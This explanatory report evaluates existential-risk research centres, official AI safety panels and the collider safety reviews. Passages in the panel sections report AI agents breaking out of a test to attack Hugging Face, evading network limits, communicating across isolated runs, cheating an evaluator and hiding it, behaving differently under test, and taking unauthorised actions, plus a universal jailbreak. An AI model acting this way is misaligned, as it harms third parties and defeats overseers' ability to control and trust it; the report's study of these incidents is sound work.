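CSER describes its achievements on its website, and the University of Cambridge described more in its 2021 case study. The case study cites twelve items of evidence, six of them testimonials. One testimonial is from the president of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that Tallinn also co-founded.

A piece of work counts towards Rees's standard only if it reaches someone who can act on it and that person's action makes a catastrophe less likely. The table shows these steps separately.

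| Claimed result | What CSER did | Documented use | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico conference on AI, 2015 | Helped to organise it | Researchers signed an open letter, and new grants for AI safety followed | Unknown; depends on what the research achieved |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2016 | Launched it, with £10 million over ten years | The new centre joined a coalition of AI companies and charities | Unknown |
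| Report on malicious uses of AI, 2018 | Co-wrote it | Official reports cited it, and OpenAI delayed a release | Probably very small |
| Scans for new hazards in biology | Brought experts together to list emerging issues | None in the case study | Unknown |
| Vatican workshop, 2014 | The chair of its board co-organised it | A report from the workshop partly informed a papal encyclical | Unknown |
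| Policy advice | Wrote submissions and helped to create a parliamentary group | Members of Parliament held events, and a peer drafted a bill | None visible so far |
| Master's degree | Designed a one-year course | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, after both the Vatican workshop and the Puerto Rico conference, so these two results owed more to the contacts of CSER's founders and advisers than to its research. Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER's board, already belonged to one of the Vatican's academies. After the workshop in May 2014, he spoke to Pope Francis and encouraged him to talk about climate change. Dasgupta was then a lead author of the academies' report, which Cambridge says partly informed the 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*. He may have influenced the encyclical's content on climate, but Francis would almost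 certainly have written one anyway, because the Vatican had already said in January 2014 that he was drafting a text on ecology.

Several organisations can claim a part in the Puerto Rico conference. CSER says it helped to organise the event and that thousands of research leaders signed the resulting letter. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes it as a Future of Life Institute conference in which the Oxford institute took part. Cambridge also says CSER inspired the Finnish government to commission a report on existential risk and diplomacy, while Sandberg lists that report among the policy work to which the Oxford institute contributed. These accounts can all be true, but a donor who added up each group's claimed achievements would count the conference and the report more than once.

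The Leverhulme Centre is funded by a large grant for further research, so it is more a resource than a result. But CSER did persuade an established British charity to pay for work on AI in 2016, when few universities took its long-term risks seriously.

#### The malicious use report

CSER wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and several other organisations, after a joint workshop. The report warned that criminals and hostile governments could use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda. It also suggested that researchers should sometimes assess the risks of a result before publishing it. A House of Lords committee cited it, as did a report from a programme backed by two American government departments, though both citations were in footnotes, according to the case study.

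The case study's best evidence of changed behaviour is that OpenAI withheld the full version of a language model, GPT-2, in early 2019. Cambridge says this followed CSER's recommendation. However, OpenAI employees were among the report's authors, and the company had announced in April 2018 that it expected safety concerns to make it publish less. The report may have helped OpenAI explain its decision, but it can hardly have given the company the idea. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, so any benefit of withholding it must have come from the example set for more dangerous models. Cambridge's evidence for a wider change in the AI community is a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, the coalition that the Leverhulme Centre had joined.

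#### Looking for new hazards in biology

A horizon scan is a systematic search for developments that might become important. Experts each propose some, score the combined list in private, discuss it and score it again. CSER researchers led two scans of biological engineering, published in 2017 and 2020, and each produced a list of 20 issues. These scans are the closest CSER comes to finding hazards that nobody had taken seriously. Unlike most of its work, the lists are easy to test, because anyone can check later which issues became important and what the experts missed. The case study does not mention any government or laboratory that used the lists.

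#### Advice to governments

CSER's most traceable political result is the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. In 2018 Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge doctoral student, and her co-authors recommended that Parliament have such a group. CSER researchers then set it up with members of both Houses and ran its office for the first year. The group's coordinator said, plausibly, that it would not exist without CSER's research. But all-party groups are informal and have no power to make law.

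According to the case study, John Bird, the founder of the *Big Issue* magazine and a member of the House of Lords, confirmed that his campaign for a Future Generations Bill would not have started without CSER. Politicians rarely give an academic centre so much credit. But Wales had already passed a similar law in 2015, which Bird's campaign took as a model, so he might well have come to the idea without CSER. Bird introduced his bill in the House of Lords, but it did not become law.

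The evidence for CSER's other policy claims is weaker. Cambridge says CSER had a significant influence on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, but supports this with a copy of the advice CSER sent. To show influence, it would need to compare drafts from before and after the advice arrived. CSER's evidence to British officials includes Avin, Sundaram and colleagues' *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, for a parliamentary inquiry into extreme risks, and Maas, Cooke and colleagues' *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (2021), for the Cabinet Office. Many other organisations also answer requests for evidence, so officials could have got the same advice elsewhere.

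#### The master's degree

The new degree, an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, is the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024). CSER planned to admit the first students in October 2025, and the university is now taking applications for 2027. There is also a doctoral programme. CSER's *About the Mphil* gives the degree's aims as training researchers and producing "well-informed partners in relevant positions across policy and industry". If CSER tracked where its graduates worked, in ten years it would have better evidence of its influence than the testimonials provide now.

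### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project, but it lasted more than eighteen years. It had three paid researchers besides its director in the early years and about 40 staff at its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic. Sandberg, who worked there and wrote its final report, says the report is neither complete nor unbiased.

FHI mainly produced ideas. Bostrom's papers gave the field its usual definition of existential risk, and the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks helped turn scattered researchers into a community. Bostrom and colleagues also worked on "anthropic shadow", the problem that the past may look safer than it was because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that wiped out their own ancestors. Another FHI team used the fossil record to put an upper limit on the rate of human extinction from natural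 hazards. The limit was low enough to suggest that humans create most of today's risk, which is one reason the field pays little attention to natural hazards such as volcanoes.

Bostrom's best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), made the danger of very capable AI known to a wide audience. It began as a chapter on AI in a book about existential risk. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, credit FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California with several concepts that AI researchers still use. One is "corrigibility", an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that only a minority of the people at the two institutes had a background in technical AI research, so their ideas might not fit real systems.

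FHI also influenced people who were building AI. Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in 2011, soon after co-founding the AI company DeepMind. Contacts like this may have made developers more careful, but also keener to build the technology first.

FHI also trained people, taking on young researchers for two-year terms and funding doctoral students. Only about 30% of the people it hired had their contracts extended, and many of the others took what they had learned to other organisations. ÓhÉigeartaigh went to Cambridge to help start CSER. The largest FHI team, which worked on how governments and companies should manage AI, left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) covers research, talent development and work with policymakers.

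Officials used some of FHI's work. Eight of its researchers spoke to the UK parliament, and the prime minister quoted Ord's *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. In early 2020 FHI's biosafety team warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up a forecasting project that analysed the pandemic for several governments. Sandberg does not identify any decision that those governments made differently as a result.

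#### Why it closed

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, though not for lack of money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, enough to run the American branch of Pugwash at its 1963 budget for about forty years after adjusting for inflation. But FHI could not spend much of it because Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which it belonged, was slow to approve appointments. From 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising funds. Many of its researchers left, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

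Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator counted 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The faculty would presumably give a different account. Sandberg also admits that FHI put too little effort into its relations with the university and repeatedly misjudged how its messages would come across.

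FHI's closure complicates Price's hope that an old university could lend the subject respectability. FHI had that advantage for eighteen years, but Oxford could also close it without finding that its research was bad. GovAI, which had left Oxford three years earlier, survived.

### Three other models

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that Baum co-founded in 2011. It is not part of a university, but Baum has published more than almost anyone else in the field. One of his co-authored papers, described by Jehn and colleagues, examines what would happen if countries were cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere and a war or pandemic stopped the spraying. The warming that the particles had held back would arrive quickly, adding a second disaster to the first. Specialists in either climate or war could easily miss this possibility.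 GCRI has produced a lot of research for a very small group, but there is much less evidence of who has used it.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) produces less research of its own and relies more on conferences, grants and publicity. It used a $10 million donation from Elon Musk to start funding AI safety research in 2015, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the first round of grants. In 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and participants agreed on 23 principles for AI. California's legislature endorsed them in a resolution the next year. Unlike the rules that followed the 1975 meeting, the principles did not bind any laboratory. In 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures and a great deal of publicity, but no leading company paused.

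The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London tries to influence the British government directly by writing recommendations, briefing officials and helping to place experts in government departments. One of its directors had worked in seven departments, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*. In 2021 CLTR published *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks, with co-authors from FHI and CSER. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech.

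*Future Proof* had as one of its main proposals a chief risk officer for the whole government, who could challenge departments about the risks they were supposed to manage. A parliamentary committee called for the same post, but a UK Parliament transcript records a complaint to the committee that this "has not happened". In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker describes a September 2025 CLTR report which warned that ministers lacked the powers they would need in an AI emergency and depended heavily on companies' voluntary promises.

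#### Which model has the best-documented effects?

FHI has the best-documented effects on other researchers. Its concepts, former staff and spin-off organisations are easy to trace, and other groups confirm much of what it claims. Some of this would have happened without FHI, since outside associates, as Sandberg acknowledges, did most of the work of building the field on many topics. But in 2005 hardly any other university would have employed people to study human extinction, so FHI probably brought the subject forward by several years.

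Among bodies that aim to influence governments, those like the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) are the easiest to judge. CLTR makes specific proposals to one government, so outsiders can see whether it fails to get them adopted. A centre's claim to have put existential risk on the agenda is very hard to disprove. Most of the visible successes so far are mentions and meetings.

None of these groups has evidence of its influence as good as the Soviet archives on the ABM Treaty, partly because the groups are young and the relevant government files are still closed. It may also be because there is not yet a comparable treaty on AI or engineered pandemics, the hazards they worry about most.

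### A narrow outlook?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the field has come from inside it. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that it relied on a "techno-utopian approach" which few people outside it would accept. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER. They identified three beliefs behind the approach:

- *Transhumanism*, which in this context includes the hope that people will give rise to longer-lived, happier and more intelligent successors.
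- *Total utilitarianism*, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so that creating additional happy people is good in itself.
- *Strong longtermism*, the view that in at least some situations we ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

Together these beliefs can lead to strange conclusions. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". Cremer and Kemp point out that, on this definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years without much new technology. Most people would not put that outcome in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

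Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that the outlook is unusual. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, and total utilitarians are only a small part of that group. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. The evidence about the wider public is better. In 2019 Stefan Schubert and colleagues put Parfit's comparison of peace, a nearly total catastrophe and extinction to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most did not share Parfit's view that extinction would be uniquely bad. But the answers depended a good deal on how the question was asked, and more people agreed with him when prompted to think about the long-term consequences.

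Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry that researchers may build their own values into seemingly neutral assessments of risk, and then recommend measures that most people would consider dangerous. Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world" gives this worry some support. In it, he supposes that a future technology might let almost anyone destroy civilisation, and discusses constant surveillance of the whole population as one possible defence. He was exploring the idea and was open about its dangers, but a government looking for an excuse for such surveillance might be less careful.

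Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from arguments about what sort of future would be best, and to involve the public in decisions about that future. The first proposal is easy to accept, since someone who expects humans to stay on Earth still needs to know whether smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests. The second is harder to accept because unfamiliar hazards are neglected, as Rees complains, and public opinion is a better guide to which futures people want than to which dangers are real.

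Defenders of the field have replied that the techno-utopian approach is not dominant, or does not exist as a single approach. Cremer and Kemp treat it as a simplified type that no individual has to fit completely. This makes their claim hard to refute, because a researcher who rejects one of the three beliefs is not a counterexample. A more persuasive reply draws on Baum's argument that most measures against global catastrophes are justified by their near-term benefits, even if one ignores everyone born later. The asteroid survey is an example. If Baum is right, someone could reject all three beliefs and still support most of what the centres do.

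Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the research into three "waves", of which the techno-utopian approach was only the first. That wave began with Bostrom's papers in the early 2000s. The second formed after 2009 around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Researchers in this wave relied less on transhumanist hopes and more on longtermism. Those in the third wave draw on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and are less interested in ethics. They study how failures spread between systems such as food, finance and power, as Kemp and colleagues later did in "Climate Endgame". Beard and Torres stress that the waves overlap and that many researchers have moved between them without noticing any great change of mind.

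The count by Jehn and colleagues partly supports this picture. Before 2010, most of the literature was about the field's foundations and governance. Their share has since fallen as more practical subjects have grown, including a cluster on food security that appeared in 2015. But about a quarter of each year's publications are still about AI, whereas a study of the United Nations' digital library found that 69% of its mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. This comparison exaggerates the difference between researchers and diplomats, because Jehn and colleagues' count leaves out a lot of work on nuclear war.

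### A few rich donors

Cremer and Kemp also pointed out how much of the field's money came from a handful of technology billionaires. Tallinn co-founded CSER, and Musk gave money to FLI and FHI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, supported a $25 million FLI programme. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given more than any of them. By December 2021 its grants included $196 million for reducing risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

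Researchers may avoid conclusions their funders might dislike. Cremer and Kemp have said that some senior colleagues tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending donors. They did not know whether the fear was justified, and one prominent effective altruist responded by offering to help fund more criticism. It is reassuring that employees of two donor-funded centres could publish such a paper. But the main harm from this kind of fear would be papers that were never written, and nobody can count those.

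The argument for these donors is that other funders were worse. Sandberg recalls that in its early years FHI had to seek conventional academic grants, so it spent much of its time on subjects it considered less important, such as the ethics of human enhancement. Unrestricted donations let it choose its own questions. Public research funders prefer subjects with an established reputation, which extinction did not have in 2005. Without a few rich people with unusual interests, the field that Cremer and Kemp criticise would probably not exist.

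Dependence on them also carries a more practical risk. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud, and a charitable fund that had become one of the field's largest supporters disappeared with it. Cremer had earlier proposed reforms to effective altruist organisations, including protection for whistleblowers and more democratic decisions about funding. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows*, a post on the movement's online forum, expresses surprise at how little people publicly discussed adopting these reforms after the collapse.

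The newer organisations still get money from the old donors. By June 2022 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn. CLTR has also received over £1 million from a foundation with wider interests, so it depends on him less than it otherwise would. According to its website, its approach draws on some of the ideas of both effective altruism and social justice.

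Feinberg's professorship at CSER is another gift from a software entrepreneur, but it is an endowment rather than a grant. The professor does not have to ask the donor for more money every few years, and so is freer to conclude that some of the risks are smaller than the donor feared.

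## What can official expert panels on AI do that independent centres cannot?

A university centre usually cannot examine an AI model until its developer releases it. Since 2023 governments have set up their own expert groups on AI, and one of them, the UK AI Security Institute, tests some models before release. Two others, the team behind the International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations, review the evidence for many governments.

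### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The countries attending asked for a review of the science, and Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on the work of over 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. A government could therefore object to a sentence but lacked the veto it has in the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

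The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews existing evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. It includes no model tests of its own, so it depends on what companies and government testers disclose about unreleased models. It also makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

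In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems could not yet escape human control in any lasting way, but were improving at skills that would help them do so, such as working for long periods without supervision. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models could also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes safety tests less informative. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year".

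Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and the authors describe the range of opinion without averaging it. This is fair to the experts, but it gives little help to an official who has to choose between their views when deciding how much to spend on the problem.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's panel has a broader mandate and more formal rules. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 experts, whom the Assembly then appoints for three years. They serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They must write a yearly summary of the evidence and may add shorter briefs. They may not prescribe policy or cover military uses of AI.

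Secretary-General António Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as reported in Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American delegate complained of a "nontransparent" selection and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies". The panel has no such authority, since its role is scientific rather than regulatory, according to UN News (2026). The objection still matters because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so its government is the one best placed to act on the panel's findings. It voted against the members even though two of them are American.

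The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, four months after the members first met. They agreed on it by "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point. No government or UN office could change the findings. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report. Agreement between the two reports should therefore count for less than agreement between two unconnected groups.

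The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found that there are no reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It was more cautious about engineered pandemics. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous organisms, but the panel said the size of this risk was still poorly understood. Much of the panel's report is about other subjects, including jobs, children's safety and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly.

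The ban on military subjects leaves a large gap. The panel cannot assess autonomous weapons or the military use of AI to make biological weapons, and presumably cannot assess the use of AI in nuclear command. Leaving out military work on biological weapons matters because a government ran the largest such programme in history. CSER and the other independent centres are free to study all three subjects.

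#### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already told the police about the attack without knowing who was behind it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this incident the subject of its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had got round network restrictions and communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate. They had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all without a human directing the individual steps.

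The panel had no access to OpenAI's systems. It relied on what the two companies had disclosed and on an investigation by METR, a small non-profit that tests AI models. METR's access was also limited, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes METR's review as brief and confined to specific questions, rather than a full search for causes. The panel therefore knew less about the incident than METR, which knew less than OpenAI, even though 117 governments backed the panel.

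The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It wrote that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together in a real system.

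Some other members were uneasy about the tone of the debate. A day later, AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quoted Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive: "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer has an obvious interest in keeping the debate calm, but she may still be right. The rules require members to disclose such interests but do not exclude people who have them.

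Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief treats a company's careless security as a mystery about machines. They would rather hold the company liable in the ordinary way, whatever anyone believes about extinction. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint in July about the panel's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who design it. These objections have some merit, but the panel did say that the immediate lesson was a neglect of basic cybersecurity. It also pointed out that some losses would be too large for one firm to cover. Liability is a weak deterrent when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company many times over or leave nobody to sue it.

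### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and hires its staff. The institute says its mission is to equip governments with "an empirical understanding of advanced AI", and that it has "priority access to top models". In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. It has since tried to defeat the internal systems that companies use to monitor their own AI. But the institute has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a release.

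By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Until then it had mostly kept the results within government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* made two years of results public. In simplified tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself onto other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The testers also found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request, for every system they tried. Because these are measurements, the report needs less description of what experts believe. There is still disagreement over how much success in a simplified test reveals about the danger outside it.

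At least one of the institute's findings changed what a company did. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful requests in ways the company's safeguards missed. It said it had responded by restructuring the safeguards rather than just patching the flaw. Those safeguards exist largely to stop people from using Claude to make biological and other weapons, so the change affected a defence against an extreme risk. OpenAI described similar fixes that month.

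This is more direct than anything in CSER's record, where the best-documented results are a parliamentary group and citations in official reports. But the account comes from Anthropic, which benefits from looking responsive, and the company's own testers might have found the flaw later. The finding led Anthropic to change how it protected its models, and companies accept that kind of change more easily than a delay.

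Companies could withdraw their cooperation if the institute embarrassed them, but in September 2026 it still reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The institute has also disclosed that during one of its own routine cybersecurity tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Like the bird flu experiments, testing dangerous capabilities can itself cause accidents, a risk that a centre does not run if it only reads and writes papers.

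### Official and independent groups compared

The official bodies differ from one another almost as much as they differ from a university centre.

| Group | Access to unreleased models | Authority | Speed | Who might put pressure on it | Freedom to discuss worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | None of its own | Countries at a summit asked for it | Yearly, with shorter updates | Governments that nominate advisers | Wide, but without policy recommendations |
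| UN panel | None of its own | The General Assembly appoints it | Yearly, with briefs in between | Member states, donors and members' employers | Civilian subjects only |
| UK AI Security Institute | Some, if companies agree | Part of a government | Can report before a release | Ministers, and the companies that give access | Wide in principle, but results may stay private |
| Independent centre such as CSER | Usually none | Only its reputation | As fast as its staff can write | Donors and the host university | Almost complete |

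Access to models is the clearest advantage, but it belongs to the British institute rather than to official bodies in general. METR's investigation shows that a private group can sometimes get it too. Access also matters less for models whose weights anyone can download. For example, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026 and found it worse at hacking than the leading American models, but a university with enough computing power could have done much the same.

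The UN panel's advantage over everyone else is its authority. Most countries cannot test the most advanced models themselves, and many would distrust an assessment from the British or American government or a company. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and weakens if it loses the balance between them.

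Official science is usually criticised for being slow. In October 2026 the IPCC suspended a week of talks in Addis Ababa without agreement, although many countries wanted its next major report in time for a climate summit in 2028, according to AFP's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026). The AI panels avoid such deadlocks by not asking governments to approve their text, and the UN panel's four months were quick for an official body. But governments can disown the conclusions more easily because they never agreed to them. Four months is still a long time in AI, and the UN panel itself describes an "evidence dilemma", in which good evidence may arrive too late for policymakers to use it.

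Political pressure is harder to rule out. The General Assembly can reconsider the UN panel's terms in its 2027–28 session, so the members know that governments may soon decide whether their work continues. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, have helped to pay for the panel. The British institute depends on a single government, which could cut its budget or change its priorities. Independent centres face different pressures, from donors and universities, so a finding is more credible when both kinds of group reach it.

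None of these bodies can compel a company to do anything. The ozone panels couldn't either, but they reported to governments that had already signed a treaty and could tighten its limits. The UN's AI panel reports to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation. The panel's lack of power is therefore a smaller weakness than the absence of binding rules for its work to inform.

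The debate about pacing AI development in the autumn of 2026 was partly about filling that gap. The July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, had asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. It proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Such a law would need something like the British institute, with legal powers and enough staff to reach a verdict before the wait ended. The UN panel could help countries agree on what counts as dangerous, but it is not designed to give such verdicts.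 It published its brief on the Hugging Face attack 62 days after OpenAI's announcement.

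## Can experts put a probability on a catastrophe that has never happened?

Before two large particle colliders started up, the laboratories that ran them asked small groups of physicists whether the machines might destroy the Earth. The physicists had no past disasters to count, but they had precise theories and evidence from billions of years of similar collisions in nature. Nobody has as much to go on for engineered pandemics or AI, so if experts can work out the probability of any unprecedented catastrophe, they should be able to do it for colliders.

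### The collider reviews

In 1999, the year before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory began smashing gold nuclei together, some people worried that it might create a black hole. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek set off a second scare while trying to calm the first. He mentioned a hypothetical particle called a strangelet, and although he said a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", journalists wanted to know more. Brookhaven then had Wilczek and three colleagues review the dangers.

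Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three:

- *A black hole* might form and swallow the matter around it. They calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most about 10^-22 times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak for this.
- *The vacuum* might decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
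- *A strangelet* might convert the Earth. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, and strange matter would contain a third. A small lump of it with a negative charge could attract nuclei and turn them into more strange matter until nothing else was left.

The last of these could happen only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it survived, those lumps were negatively charged, and the collider could make them. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

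The reviewers also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with one another and with planets and stars throughout the history of the universe. In a 1983 study of the vacuum, Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut had used this evidence to estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions had happened close enough to affect us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. Since none of the natural collisions had destroyed the vacuum, the reviewers put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^47, or 2 in 10^36.

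Strangelets were harder to rule out in this way. About 10^28 high-energy collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on the surface of the Moon without destroying it. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it made would be moving fast and might break up before it could do harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space, where slow strangelets could also form. New stars would sweep these up and explode much like supernovae, but such explosions are too rare for this to happen often. This argument still has a gap, because strangelets might last long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decay before they reached a star.

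In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied the published bounds by a world population of 6 billion. The table extends this calculation to all the main bounds on a rapid strangelet disaster.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
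| Rarity of supernovae | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, less favourable assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper bounds rather than estimates, and all of them are consistent with a risk of zero. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory, which they thought was enough to rule out a disaster. Kent complained that people had presented the bounds as reassuring without asking how much risk would be acceptable. In their first draft, the Brookhaven reviewers wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this claim after Kent objected and also tightened their figures, but as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation based on the revised version. Dar and his colleagues said their bound made it safe to run RHIC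 for 500 million years. But their bound was 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to about one over that time, so it would allow the near-certain destruction of the Earth.

### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

Wilczek and his colleagues were particle and nuclear physicists. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that any delay at Brookhaven could have benefited CERN, the rival European laboratory near Geneva. CERN's own panel also declared RHIC safe, but the panel was not disinterested, because CERN was planning similar experiments.

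CERN's management later commissioned a safety review of its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) from five authors, four of whom worked at CERN. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on Earth and 10^31 times in the visible universe. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

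A black hole made in the LHC might move slowly, so they could not rely on the Earth's survival alone and made several further arguments. A microscopic black hole should evaporate at once, although nobody had observed the radiation that would cause this. If it didn't evaporate, it would probably carry an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago. Even stable, neutral ones would have stopped inside extremely dense stars, namely white dwarfs and neutron stars. If such black holes could destroy the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed these stars, but astronomers can see many very old ones.

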